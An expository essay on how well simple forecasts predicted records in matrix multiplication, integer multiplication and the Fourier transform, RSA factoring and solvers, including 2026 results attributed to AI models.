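OpenAI's October proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². A polynomial with *a* coefficients can be multiplied by one with *b* coefficients using only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications of numbers, instead of the *ab* that the obvious method uses. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the proof into an explicit algorithm and isolated the trick that makes it work.

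Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c+1₎. Instead of multiplying A by each of them, form the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply A by those. If we shift the results by suitable powers of z and add them up, all the middle terms cancel and leave

AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎

For large enough c the two terms don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one after another. This gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, which alone saves nothing because each difference is slightly longer than the original polynomials. But part of one further product fits into the run of zeros between the two remaining terms. The total is then c + 2 outputs for c multiplications, which is a net gain.

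Repeating the trick in many variables, and with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged, gives exponents as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, lower than any bound the laser method has produced. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4.

OpenAI's own argument took 13 pages, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). It proved that the algorithms exist without constructing them, and a computer checked it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. It also relied on older tools, including a theory of tensors that Strassen developed in the 1980s, but their age would not have helped a forecaster predict the date. Once the idea was public, others built on it within weeks. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave another explicit algorithm.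 OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explained a version that holds over every field (every number system with the usual four operations).

None of these papers lowered the exponent further. By mid-October Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such bounds, listed improvements on several of OpenAI's other new algorithms but none for matrix multiplication. On 22 October Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explained this by proving that no combination of the ingredients in the proof can give an exponent below 9/4. This was the same kind of result as the limits of 2014, which another method had got past, and for a month nobody could tell whether that would happen again.

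### Forecasts from 1980, 1990 and 2025

A simple way to extrapolate is to assume that the bound will go on falling at its average rate over the previous ten years.

| Forecast made in | For | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2.752 | 2.3755 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 1.971 | 2.3755 |
| 2025 | August 2026 | 2.3712 | 2.3712 |
| 2025 | October 2026 | 2.3712 | 2.25 |

Extrapolating in 1980 from the slow years after Strassen predicted only about a fifteenth of the improvement that followed. Extrapolating in 1990 from the burst of progress predicted an exponent below 2, which is impossible. Using the average rate since 1969 instead would have given 2.170 for 2000, still far too low. The best forecast in 1990 was no change, but in 1980 that forecast would have been slightly worse than extrapolation.

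The forecast from 2025 was off by only about 0.00001 for August 2026. In October, the actual fall was about 800 times the predicted one. Extrapolation worked while people were refining one method, but its accuracy in August was no indication that it would fail two months later.

A forecaster could instead have counted breakthroughs. In the 56 years to 2025, the bound fell by more than 0.1 in a single step three times. If such drops follow a Poisson process, that rate gives about a 5% chance of another in any one year and 41% in a decade. This would have been a more honest forecast, although the 0.1 threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The long wait since 1990 would have justified a lower rate, but by August 2026 AI models were solving open problems in mathematics, which was a reason to raise it.

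### The proof that ω is exactly 9/4

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that matrix multiplication needs a constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², and the constant does not affect the exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the new 111-page argument. An algorithm that beat 9/4 could be used repeatedly to compress a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows.

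The number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture. The proof assigns each tensor a quantity that behaves like a distance. In the critical case, three points sit at the ends of three equal arms that meet in the middle. If each arm has length 1, every pair of points is 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. Zhou gives the quantity for one bit shared by all three points as 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

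The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which are fixed lists of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on the matrix entries. The result must be exact for all possible entries. The version checked in Lean leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that work on the binary digits of the entries or give only approximate answers, just as the lower bound for comparison sorting doesn't cover counting sort.

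Most specialists had expected ω to equal 2. Ambainis and colleagues called this a common conjecture in 2014. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in it, but he doubted them because there was no strong argument for the conjecture. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the lower bound surprised him even more than the value, because he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

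The mistaken belief that the exponent was 2 would also have spoiled forecasts. From 1969 to 1990 the gap between the bound and 2 shrank by about 3.6% a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of 2.18 for 2010, which no arithmetic circuit can reach. In 2025 the bound seemed to have 0.371 left to fall, but it had only 0.121. Maier suggests that the true value also explains why progress stalled near 2.37, but that is well above 9/4, so the limits of the laser method are a better explanation. The exponent can no longer improve, though constant factors and other terms that don't affect it still can. Other researchers already build on the result, for example in *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026).

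### The exponent and practical speed

The 9/4 algorithm is as impractical as the other record algorithms since 1990, and Pass calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. For a matrix with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 2,200 times smaller than Strassen's n^2.807, so the new algorithm is slower at that size if its constant factor is more than 2,200 times Strassen's. If the factor were a trillion times Strassen's, the new algorithm would be faster only for matrices with more than about 3 × 10^21 rows.

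Strassen's algorithm itself is practical for matrices with more than a few hundred rows, and a separate group of researchers looks for better methods at small, fixed sizes. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Methods with 48 or fewer have existed since 1968, but they assume that a × b equals b × a, which is false when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that does work on blocks, the first such improvement for ordinary real or complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes in all, matching the best known result in 38 and improving on it in 14.

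Used recursively, the 48-multiplication method has an exponent of about 2.792, which would have been a record only until 1979. But it saves work at sizes people use. On matrices with 4,096 rows, six levels of recursion need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, though extra additions may offset some of that saving. The November theorem does little to limit further progress at sizes as small as 4 × 4, where it guarantees only that every method needs at least 12 multiplications.

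## Integer multiplication and the Fourier transform, 1960 to 2026

Experts on multiplying whole numbers twice mistook the best known method for the best possible one. Most specialists in matrix multiplication made the opposite mistake and expected that record to fall further than it can. The main records for multiplying whole numbers since 1971 have all relied on the discrete Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into frequencies, so the record for whole numbers is closely tied to the record for the transform.

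### Three multiplications instead of four

The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a Moscow seminar of his conjecture that no method could do better. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, came back with a faster method (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

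Take 12 × 34. The schoolbook method needs four small multiplications, but Karatsuba's needs only three:

- 1 × 3 = 3
- 2 × 4 = 8
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21

Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 10, which equals 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, the number of tens. The answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408.

As with Strassen's formulas for matrices, the saving grows when the trick is repeated. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the method splits the numbers into 12, 34, 56 and 78 and treats these as digits, which leaves three smaller products. Each of these takes three small multiplications, so the total is nine instead of 16. For numbers with 1,024 digits, ten rounds of splitting leave about 59,000 small multiplications instead of about a million. Doubling the length triples the work, so the method takes about n^1.585 steps.

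### From digits to frequencies

The digits of a number can also serve as the coefficients of a polynomial. The number 12 becomes z + 2 and 34 becomes 3z + 4. Their product is 3z² + 10z + 8, which equals 408 when z is 10. The product can also be found from its values at a few points. Multiplying the values of the two polynomials at z = 0, 1 and −1 gives 8, 21 and 1, and only one polynomial of degree two or less takes those values at those points. Long numbers need many such points, and computing the values one at a time would again take about n² steps.

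The discrete Fourier transform uses points that make this quicker. Let ζ = exp(2πi/n), a complex number whose nth power is 1. The transform of a list x₀, x₁, …, x₍n−1₎ consists of the n values

X₍j₎ = x₀ + x₁ζ^j + x₂ζ^(2j) + … + x₍n−1₎ζ^((n−1)j)

so it evaluates a polynomial at all the powers of ζ. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform. It separates the entries in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results in about n steps. As with merge sort, the repeated halving gives a total of O(n log n) steps.

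In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used fast Fourier transforms to multiply n-bit whole numbers in O(n log n log log n) steps. They conjectured that the fewest steps possible was on the order of n log n. In 2007, Martin Fürer replaced the log log n factor with K^(log* n), where K is a constant and log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. Several papers then reduced K to 4, before Harvey and van der Hoeven removed the factor altogether in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Their technique, which they called Gaussian resampling, turns the problem into multidimensional transforms whose side lengths are all powers of two, which older methods can compute quickly.

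| Year | Result by | Steps to multiply two n-digit numbers | Years since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | – |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n | 11 |
| 2007 | Fürer | n log n × K^(log* n) | 36 |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | 12 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | slightly below n log n | 7 |

The later entries improve on earlier ones only for extremely long numbers. For a number with a billion binary digits, log log n is about 5, while 4^(log* n) is 1,024.

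The Fourier transform has a much shorter series of records. Leo Bluestein extended the n log n bound to lists of any length in 1970, and later work reduced the constant factor. According to Yao and Liu's *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), Josh Alman and Kevin Rao had reduced it to 15/4 by 2023 for lengths that are powers of two. But the asymptotic running time did not improve for 61 years.

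### What the gaps would have predicted

A forecaster with only the dates of the multiplication records could have assumed that the next gap would equal the last one or the average of all gaps so far.

| After the record of | Forecast from the last gap | Forecast from the average gap | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1982 | 1982 | 2007 |
| 2007 | 2043 | 2030 or 2031 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2031 | 2039 | October 2026 |
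| October 2026 | 2033 | 2043 | within days |

The best of these forecasts missed by about five years, and most missed by more than ten. The first was far too early and all the later ones were too late. The forecasts depend on which results count as records, since including the papers that reduced K would split the 12-year gap into shorter ones.

The Poisson process gives probabilities instead of single dates. If advances came every 11 years on average, a wait as long as the one after 1971 had a 4% chance. The average gap up to 2019 implied about a 30% chance of another record within seven years, so the timing of the 2026 result was not surprising. A forecaster who ignored the mathematics and used this base rate would have done better than one who trusted the experts, most of whom thought there was nothing left to find.

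### Why n log n looked final

The 1971 conjecture claimed that an n log n algorithm exists and that no algorithm is faster. Harvey and van der Hoeven described their result as verifying the first claim, but in the published paper's abstract they wrote of "confirming" the whole conjecture. In *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, CNRS, France's national research agency, described the remaining problem as "proving that no quicker method exists", with little suggestion that the second claim might be false.

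There were reasons to believe that n log n was optimal. The record for integer multiplication had reached exactly the figure that Schönhage and Strassen predicted 48 years earlier, and the Fourier transform had stayed at the same figure for even longer. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) mentions a parallel with sorting by comparison, which provably needs about n log n steps. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern showed that n log n is optimal for the Fourier transform if the calculation never multiplies by a constant larger than one in absolute value. Christos Papadimitriou and Nir Ailon later proved similar bounds under other restrictions (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*).

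None of this ruled out a faster algorithm, because nobody had proved without such restrictions that the Fourier transform needs more than a constant multiple of n steps. A forecaster who checked only proven lower bounds would have seen room for a speedup of up to a factor of log n.

A belief in optimality affects a forecast in two ways, which a small extension of the Poisson formula separates:

P(advance in t years) = P(a faster algorithm exists) × (1 − exp(−rate × t))

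Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a faster algorithm exists, and that if it does, researchers would find it at a rate of 5% a year. The chance of an advance within ten years is then about 20%. If the forecaster is 95% sure that the current algorithm is optimal, the chance drops to 2%. Researchers who share this belief will mostly work on something else, and if that lowers the rate to 1% a year, the chance drops to 0.5%.

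The lack of effort also makes a long wait less informative. If the chance of an advance was 5% a year, the Fourier transform had only a 5% chance of going 61 years without one, so the wait would have been fair evidence that none was possible. At 1% a year, the chance of such a wait was 54%, and it would have been weak evidence. Nobody has counted how many people looked for a faster transform in those years, so it is hard to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

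Karatsuba's discovery suggests that effort can matter a lot. According to Murtagh, mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that n² was the limit, but Karatsuba disproved the conjecture within a week of Kolmogorov presenting it to a room of students. An AI model can also spend effort on a problem that a human researcher would consider hopeless. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, congratulated OpenAI's model on its "perseverance against unfathomable odds" and wrote that most of the other surprising results released with the algorithm "were at least supposed to be true".

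### How the 2026 algorithm saves work

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced the release of many results from an unreleased model in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They included new algorithms for both problems, in papers dated 23 and 25 September, along with improved bounds on several other problems. The new running times have the form

O(n (log n)^(1 − s))

where s is the saving in the exponent of the logarithm. For multiplication s was 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55, and for the Fourier transform it was 10^−13.

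The multiplication algorithm follows the usual steps. It cuts each number into pieces, transforms the two lists of pieces, multiplies them entry by entry, transforms the result back and carries the digits. The gain comes from a faster method for the transforms, which *What AI math is like* (2026) outlines.

The algorithm uses lists whose length is a product of different primes. For a list of 15 entries, entry v goes to position (v mod 3, v mod 5) in a 3 × 5 grid. Short transforms along the grid's rows and columns then give the transform of the whole list. With k primes, the grid has k dimensions.

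Each short transform consists of multiplications by constants and butterflies, which are steps that combine two values. The new algorithm lines up the butterflies so that many of them happen in all k directions at once, whereas the ordinary approach would finish one direction before starting the next. The aligned butterflies form a Walsh transform, which places 2^k values at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines them in pairs along each direction in turn. Each Walsh transform takes k rounds, and the algorithm must perform an enormous number of these transforms.

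Doing these transforms in a batch takes slightly less computation than doing them separately. A series of additions and subtractions can make two transforms swap places partway through, which could in principle save two of their combined 2k rounds. But only data at the same stage can be added together, and getting two transforms to matching stages uses up the rounds saved. In a large enough batch, however, a small saving remains.

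The saving in Yao and Liu is small. In the circuit they analyse, each job has a rank, the number of directions it covers. The jobs the circuit completes have a total rank of 239,886, while the component calculations it performs have a total rank of 239,134, about 0.3% less. After some adjustment, every component is smaller than every job, so the same trick can speed up the components, then their components, and so on. The number of levels grows with log log n, and the small savings at each level multiply into a power of log n.

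The size of this advance depends on the measure. As numbers get longer, any fixed power of log n eventually outgrows log log n, so by Harvey's reckoning the step was far larger than those of 2007 and 2019, whatever the value of s. But for any number a computer could store, the original saving was too small to measure.

### Refinements within a week

The savings rose almost as soon as the papers were public. The figures up to 12 October come from Big O Speedrun.

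| Date in 2026 | Saving for multiplication | Saving for the Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 1.6 × 10^−55 | 10^−13 |
| 9 October | – | 0.00075 |
| 11 October | 0.00152 | 0.00102 |
| 12 October | 0.00160 | – |
| About 22 October | 0.00300 | – |
| November | – | 0.00302 |

In six days, the saving grew by a factor of about 10^52 for multiplication and about 10^10 for the Fourier transform. Based on the historical average gap of 16.5 years between multiplication records, the chance of a new one in the first week would have been about 0.1%.

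With the refinements, one discovery clearly triggered others. Before October, the four gaps between multiplication records had a burstiness of −0.18, close to the zero expected of a Poisson process. Adding only the three later multiplication entries in the table raises it to 0.11, and counting every small refinement would raise it much further.

Research effort also rose sharply. Online contributors shared their work in a public repository, whose numbered entries had reached 569 by 12 October. *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, a proposal by 1337isnot1337 from about 22 October, was number 4,441. AI models probably made this pace possible. Harvey, one of the few people who knew the 2019 algorithm in detail, understood only a small part of the new paper after two weeks of hard work. Harvey also consulted an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, which seemed to follow the whole paper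 in minutes.

Progress then levelled off. Yao and Liu, who used OpenAI's Codex throughout their work, raised the certified saving for the Fourier transform from 0.00302016 to 0.0030201659, a gain of about six billionths. They kept the existing circuit, tightened the numerical estimates and raised one parameter of the construction from 7,760 to 11,640. They calculated that the saving could not exceed about 0.003020165977 without a better circuit, so further tuning could add almost nothing.

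That limit helped forecast refinements of the same circuit, much as the limits of the laser method did for matrix multiplication, but it did not help forecast a different approach. The day after the October release, Cook had correctly guessed that the small improvement on n log n might grow, but did not predict when or by how much.

### The proved optimum of November

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n times the square root of log n operations, and no fewer. In the form used above, the saving is 0.5, about 165 times the best figure from earlier that month. The theorem applies to linear circuits, in which each gate adds two earlier values after multiplying each by a constant. More precisely, according to Maier, every such circuit needs at least a constant multiple of n(log n)^(1/2) gates, and n(log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any positive ε. The proofs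 of both bounds have been checked in Lean.

The faster method again starts from the Walsh transform. When many inputs go through it together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial predicts almost every output exactly. The polynomial's degree grows only as the square root of the number of directions, which explains the square root in the result. The positions where the prediction fails are known beforehand, so the circuit can correct them separately.

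The lower bound uses the same geometric ideas as the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. If a circuit for the Fourier transform were too small, its matrix could be split into two simple parts, one of low rank (with few independent rows) and one with few nonzero entries. The proof shows that a Fourier matrix cannot be split this way.

For linear circuits, this result rules out any further improvement beyond constant factors and arbitrarily small powers of log n, so a forecaster no longer needs to estimate how often larger gains arrive. Before October, the forecast that no larger gain would come relied on the conjecture that n log n was optimal.

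The proof leaves some related series open. Linear circuits count only gates, but the October algorithm for the Fourier transform ran in a model that also counts the work of preparing constants and looking up stored values. The record for integer multiplication counts operations on individual binary digits, and the November theorem sets no lower limit on that kind of calculation. *What AI math is like* describes the October multiplication algorithm as "already not optimal". The restricted bound of 1973 also still holds, so any circuit that beats n log n by more than a constant factor must use some constants larger than one.

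None of the new algorithms is useful at practical sizes. Even without its very large constant factors, an algorithm with a saving of 0.0016 would reduce the work for a billion-digit multiplication by about half a per cent. To halve the work, the numbers would need about 2^(10^188) digits. The November method could speed up a transform of a million samples by a factor of four or five at most, before accounting for its constant factors. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the fast Fourier transform.

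## Records in factoring large numbers

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as in 15 = 3 × 5. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take years. The encryption system RSA relies on this difference, because anyone who can factor the number in a public RSA key can read the messages encrypted with it. Anyone choosing a key length therefore needs to know how large a number people will be able to factor in ten or twenty years. Several experts published forecasts, and enough time has passed to score them.

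### What counts as a record

A factoring record is a finished calculation with a definite date and size, whereas the records for multiplying matrices and whole numbers are proofs about running times. Anyone can check a factoring record by dividing the number by one of the factors, as Scientific American points out.

According to diodesign's *Factors Found in 200-Digit RSA Challenge*, RSA Security issued a series of challenge numbers in March 1991 to track how hard factoring was in practice. MathWorld (2003) lists the dates they were factored, from RSA-100 in April 1991 to RSA-576 in December 2003, and prizes of up to $200,000 for those still unfactored. The number in some names is the length in decimal digits and in others the length in bits (binary digits), so RSA-250 has 250 decimal digits but RSA-896 has 270.

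A number's length is a fair measure of how hard it is to factor only if the number has no convenient structure. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, describes completing the factorisation of the 309-digit number 2^1024 + 1 in 1995, long before anyone factored a 200-digit challenge number. All but one of its prime factors had 40 digits or fewer, which made them much easier to find. *Progress in general purpose factoring*, by AI Impacts, therefore dates the record for a given length to the first time somebody factored a number at least that long with a general-purpose method. AI Impacts also has the impression that people tried fairly consistently to factor longer numbers, so the dates are not by-products of some other goal.

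### Methods, machines and effort

The main methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. For 8,051 this is easy, because 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. For a long number, a computer has to collect millions of partial results and combine them into a suitable pair of squares. The quadratic sieve, the leading method of the 1980s and early 1990s, takes about

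exp((ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2))

steps to factor N, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln N is roughly proportional to the number of digits. Its successor, the number field sieve, takes about

exp(c × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

with c about 1.92 for general numbers. Both formulas depend on plausible but unproven assumptions. The smaller power of ln N makes the cost of the number field sieve grow more slowly, and it overtakes the quadratic sieve at about 110 digits.

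Switching from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve greatly reduced the computing needed to set records. Brent measures this work in MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is the output of a machine that performs a million instructions a second for a year. A 129-digit number took about 5,000 MIPS-years with the quadratic sieve in 1994, and the 130-digit record of 1996 took about 1,000 with the number field sieve. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) described this as "only a fraction" of the earlier computing time. A 155-digit number took 8,000 MIPS-years with the number field sieve in 1999, while scaling up the 1994 figure suggests that the quadratic sieve would have needed roughly half a million.

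Smaller improvements to the new method followed. Choosing better polynomials made it more than ten times faster for numbers of 140 to 155 digits. By the formula, factoring a 155-digit number should have taken 6.5 times as long as factoring a 140-digit number, but it took only four times as long.

Hardware also improved. According to AI Impacts, the computing power used for record factorisations grew ten-thousand-fold, roughly in line with the falling price of computing, though it is unclear how much of the progress this explains. Running an old method on new machines gives some idea of hardware's contribution. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a quadratic sieve program for graphics processors (GPUs), can factor RSA-100 in under a minute on a single 2026 GPU. In July 2026 it factored a 155-digit number, well beyond the quadratic sieve's record in the 1990s.

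Setting a factoring record takes a good method, fast machines, and someone willing to devote the computing time. Schneier (2020) reported in *RSA-250 Factored* that the 250-digit record took about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for one processor core. The team spread the work over tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

### Forecasts before 2000

Experts in the 1970s greatly underestimated how quickly factoring would improve. Schneier (1995), in *Factoring*, recalls that the mathematician Richard Guy wrote in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored general numbers of around 80 digits before 2000. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, said that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but researchers factored a 129-digit number in 1994.

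Forecasters in the 1990s made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Schneier called predictions foolish but observed that the length of the numbers people could factor doubled every decade. That rule, applied to the 129-digit record of 1994, gives 258 digits in 2004 and 516 in 2014, while the actual records were 174 and 232. A Rose-Hulman course table, based on figures by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, lists five days as the time open projects would need to factor a 1,024-bit number in 2004. Nobody has yet publicly factored a challenge number of that size.

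A forecast about methods was more accurate. A reply to Schneier's text, in *Re: Factoring – State of the Art and Predictions* (1995), suggested that the number field sieve was probably the last advance in its line of methods and that further gains would need a scheme nobody yet knew of. Every public record in the next 31 years used the number field sieve, which is consistent with that view.

### Brent's straight line

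In 2000 Brent extrapolated the records mathematically. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the logarithm of the available computation rises in a straight line with the year. The logarithm of the number field sieve's running time is proportional to (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3). The second factor changes slowly, so Brent treated it as constant. That leaves the cube root of the number of digits, D, rising in a straight line with the year, Y. Fitting the line to records from 1964 to 2000 gave

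Y = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

The cube root of 309 is 6.76, so for a 309-digit (1,024-bit) number the formula gives 13.24 × 6.76 + 1928.6 = 2018.1, which agrees with Brent's published forecast of 2018. The other dates below come from the same formula.

| Digits | Bits | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 512 | late 1999 | August 1999 | used in the fit |
| 174 | 576 | mid-2002 | December 2003 | 1.4 years late |
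| 200 | 663 | early 2006 | May 2005 | 8 months early |
| 232 | 768 | late 2009 | 2009 | less than a year |
| 250 | 829 | early 2012 | February 2020 | 8 years late |
| 260 | 862 | early 2013 | September 2026 | nearly 14 years late |
| 270 | 896 | early 2014 | September 2026 | 12.5 years late |
| 309 | 1,024 | early 2018 | none public | nearly 9 years late so far |

The line was very accurate for a decade, then failed badly. It implied a record of about 407 digits by September 2026, but the actual record was 270. The simplification in the formula did not cause this failure. Restoring the slowly changing factor, and drawing the line through the first and last records that Brent used, delays the forecasts for 250 and 270 digits by only a year or two.

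Brent also made a more cautious estimate, that faster hardware without better algorithms would add three or four digits a year, about half of what the line implied for the near future. Starting from 155 digits in 1999, that rate gives 186 to 196 digits by the end of 2009, far below the actual 232. By September 2026 it gives 236 to 263, much closer to the actual record than the line. Brent had also warned that the recent acceleration owed much to algorithmic improvements "which seem unlikely to be repeated". He forecast that 1,024-bit keys would stay secure for at least fifteen years unless someone found a completely new algorithm or built a practical quantum computer, and the public record is consistent with that forecast.

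Grace estimated in a 2013 survey of six domains, including factoring, that the factoring record had grown by 5.5 digits a year over the previous two decades. At that rate, the record would have risen from 232 digits in 2009 to 250 in 2013 and 270 by the end of 2016. These dates are about seven and ten years too early. The steady rate was slightly more accurate than Brent's line because his line curves upwards when digits are plotted against years, but both forecasts relied on the conditions of the 1990s lasting.

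### Why the records slowed

The running-time formula also gives an estimate of how much more work each new record needed. The last column below assumes that computing power doubled every 18 months, the version of Moore's law that Brent used.

| Period | Record, in digits | Increase in work | Increase from Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2009 | 155 to 232 | about 6,000 times | about 120 times |
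| 2009–2020 | 232 to 250 | about 6 times | about 110 times |
| 2020–2026 | 250 to 270 | about 7 times | about 20 times |

In the first period the work grew about fifty times more than hardware performance did, so researchers must have used many more machines, better programs, or both. In the second it grew far less than Moore's law would have allowed. Hardware progress slowed in those years, but even a tenfold gain would have covered the sixfold increase in work. Researchers could have factored a longer number with the same method and the available machines well before 2020, which suggests a lack of effort.

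People had reasons to lose interest. RSA had ended its challenge and withdrawn the prizes, which it no longer considered necessary to the field, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Keys had also become much longer than any number that could be factored, and the recommended minimum was 2,048 bits. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the 250-digit record, argued in SciTechDaily that regular records were still needed for choosing safe key lengths.

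The 232-digit record stood for ten years, until the same team factored a 240-digit number in December 2019. Two months later the team reached 250 digits, or 829 bits, and the record then stayed there for six and a half years. AI Impacts found that half of the records between 1988 and 2009 came less than two years after the previous one. If records had kept arriving at random at about that rate, the chance of a ten-year wait would have been about 3%, and the chance of a six-and-a-half-year wait about 10%. Two such waits suggest that the rate had fallen.

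### Two records in sixteen days

*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 using Claude, the company's AI model. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors. These results raised the record from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896.

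Neither result needed a new algorithm. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the calculations used otherwise idle machines. Scientific American at first reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts from Cognition's agent, Devin. Later reports, including *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo), say AI agents helped. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, attributes the year's results to faster engineering of the number field sieve.

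Each of the two steps needed only about 2.6 times as much work as the one before. Six years of hardware improvements could probably have supplied most of that increase, so the records may have been possible for some time before anyone attempted them. The agents reduced the specialist programming needed, and using the idle machines avoided much of the cost.

Extrapolating the slow progress from 2009 to 2020, at about 1.8 digits a year, would have put the 270-digit record in 2031, nearly five years too late. A forecaster who looked at the cost of the calculation would have known that a longer record was feasible, but would still have needed to guess when somebody would try. (How closely effort and records move together in general is a question for statistical models.)

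By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. The formula assumes today's best published method, so it could overstate the work if the method improves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor old 1,024-bit keys.

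### Discoveries that stay secret

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

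The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the best published method for factoring is still the best one known. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) had reported a rumour in late November that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fundamentally faster method. A likely source was a set of Google Research papers that analysed the existing number field sieve without making it faster. Neither the rumour nor the statement is enough evidence to add an entry to the factoring series.

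Secrecy makes any forecast from public records less reliable. If researchers withhold half of their discoveries, an arrival rate estimated from published ones will be half the true rate, and a decade with few published discoveries may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of progress. Later disclosures can correct the data only if they include the dates of the discoveries. In the 1990s, Odlyzko allowed for this problem by making separate estimates for open and covert projects. Somebody may have secretly factored a number longer than the 270-digit public record.

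## Solvers and chess programs that improve a little every year

Some factoring records stood for a decade, but other kinds of program improve almost every year. Among them are chess programs and solvers, which are general-purpose programs for finding an answer that meets a list of conditions. Developers test them on benchmarks (fixed collections of problems) or against one another, so their progress appears in seconds or rating points instead of asymptotic running times. Grace collected several such series in the 2013 survey of six domains. Leaving out factoring, the main results were:

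| Domain | Average progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | 5–15% less time each year | largely excluded |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | one stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Integer programming | speed doubled every year | excluded |
| Physics simulations | fast, on selected examples | about half |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | not separated |

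Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware and that the gains were fairly smooth on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

### The satisfiability competitions

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must either find values that make the formula true or show that there are none. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible combinations of values, so the solver must rule out huge numbers of them at once.

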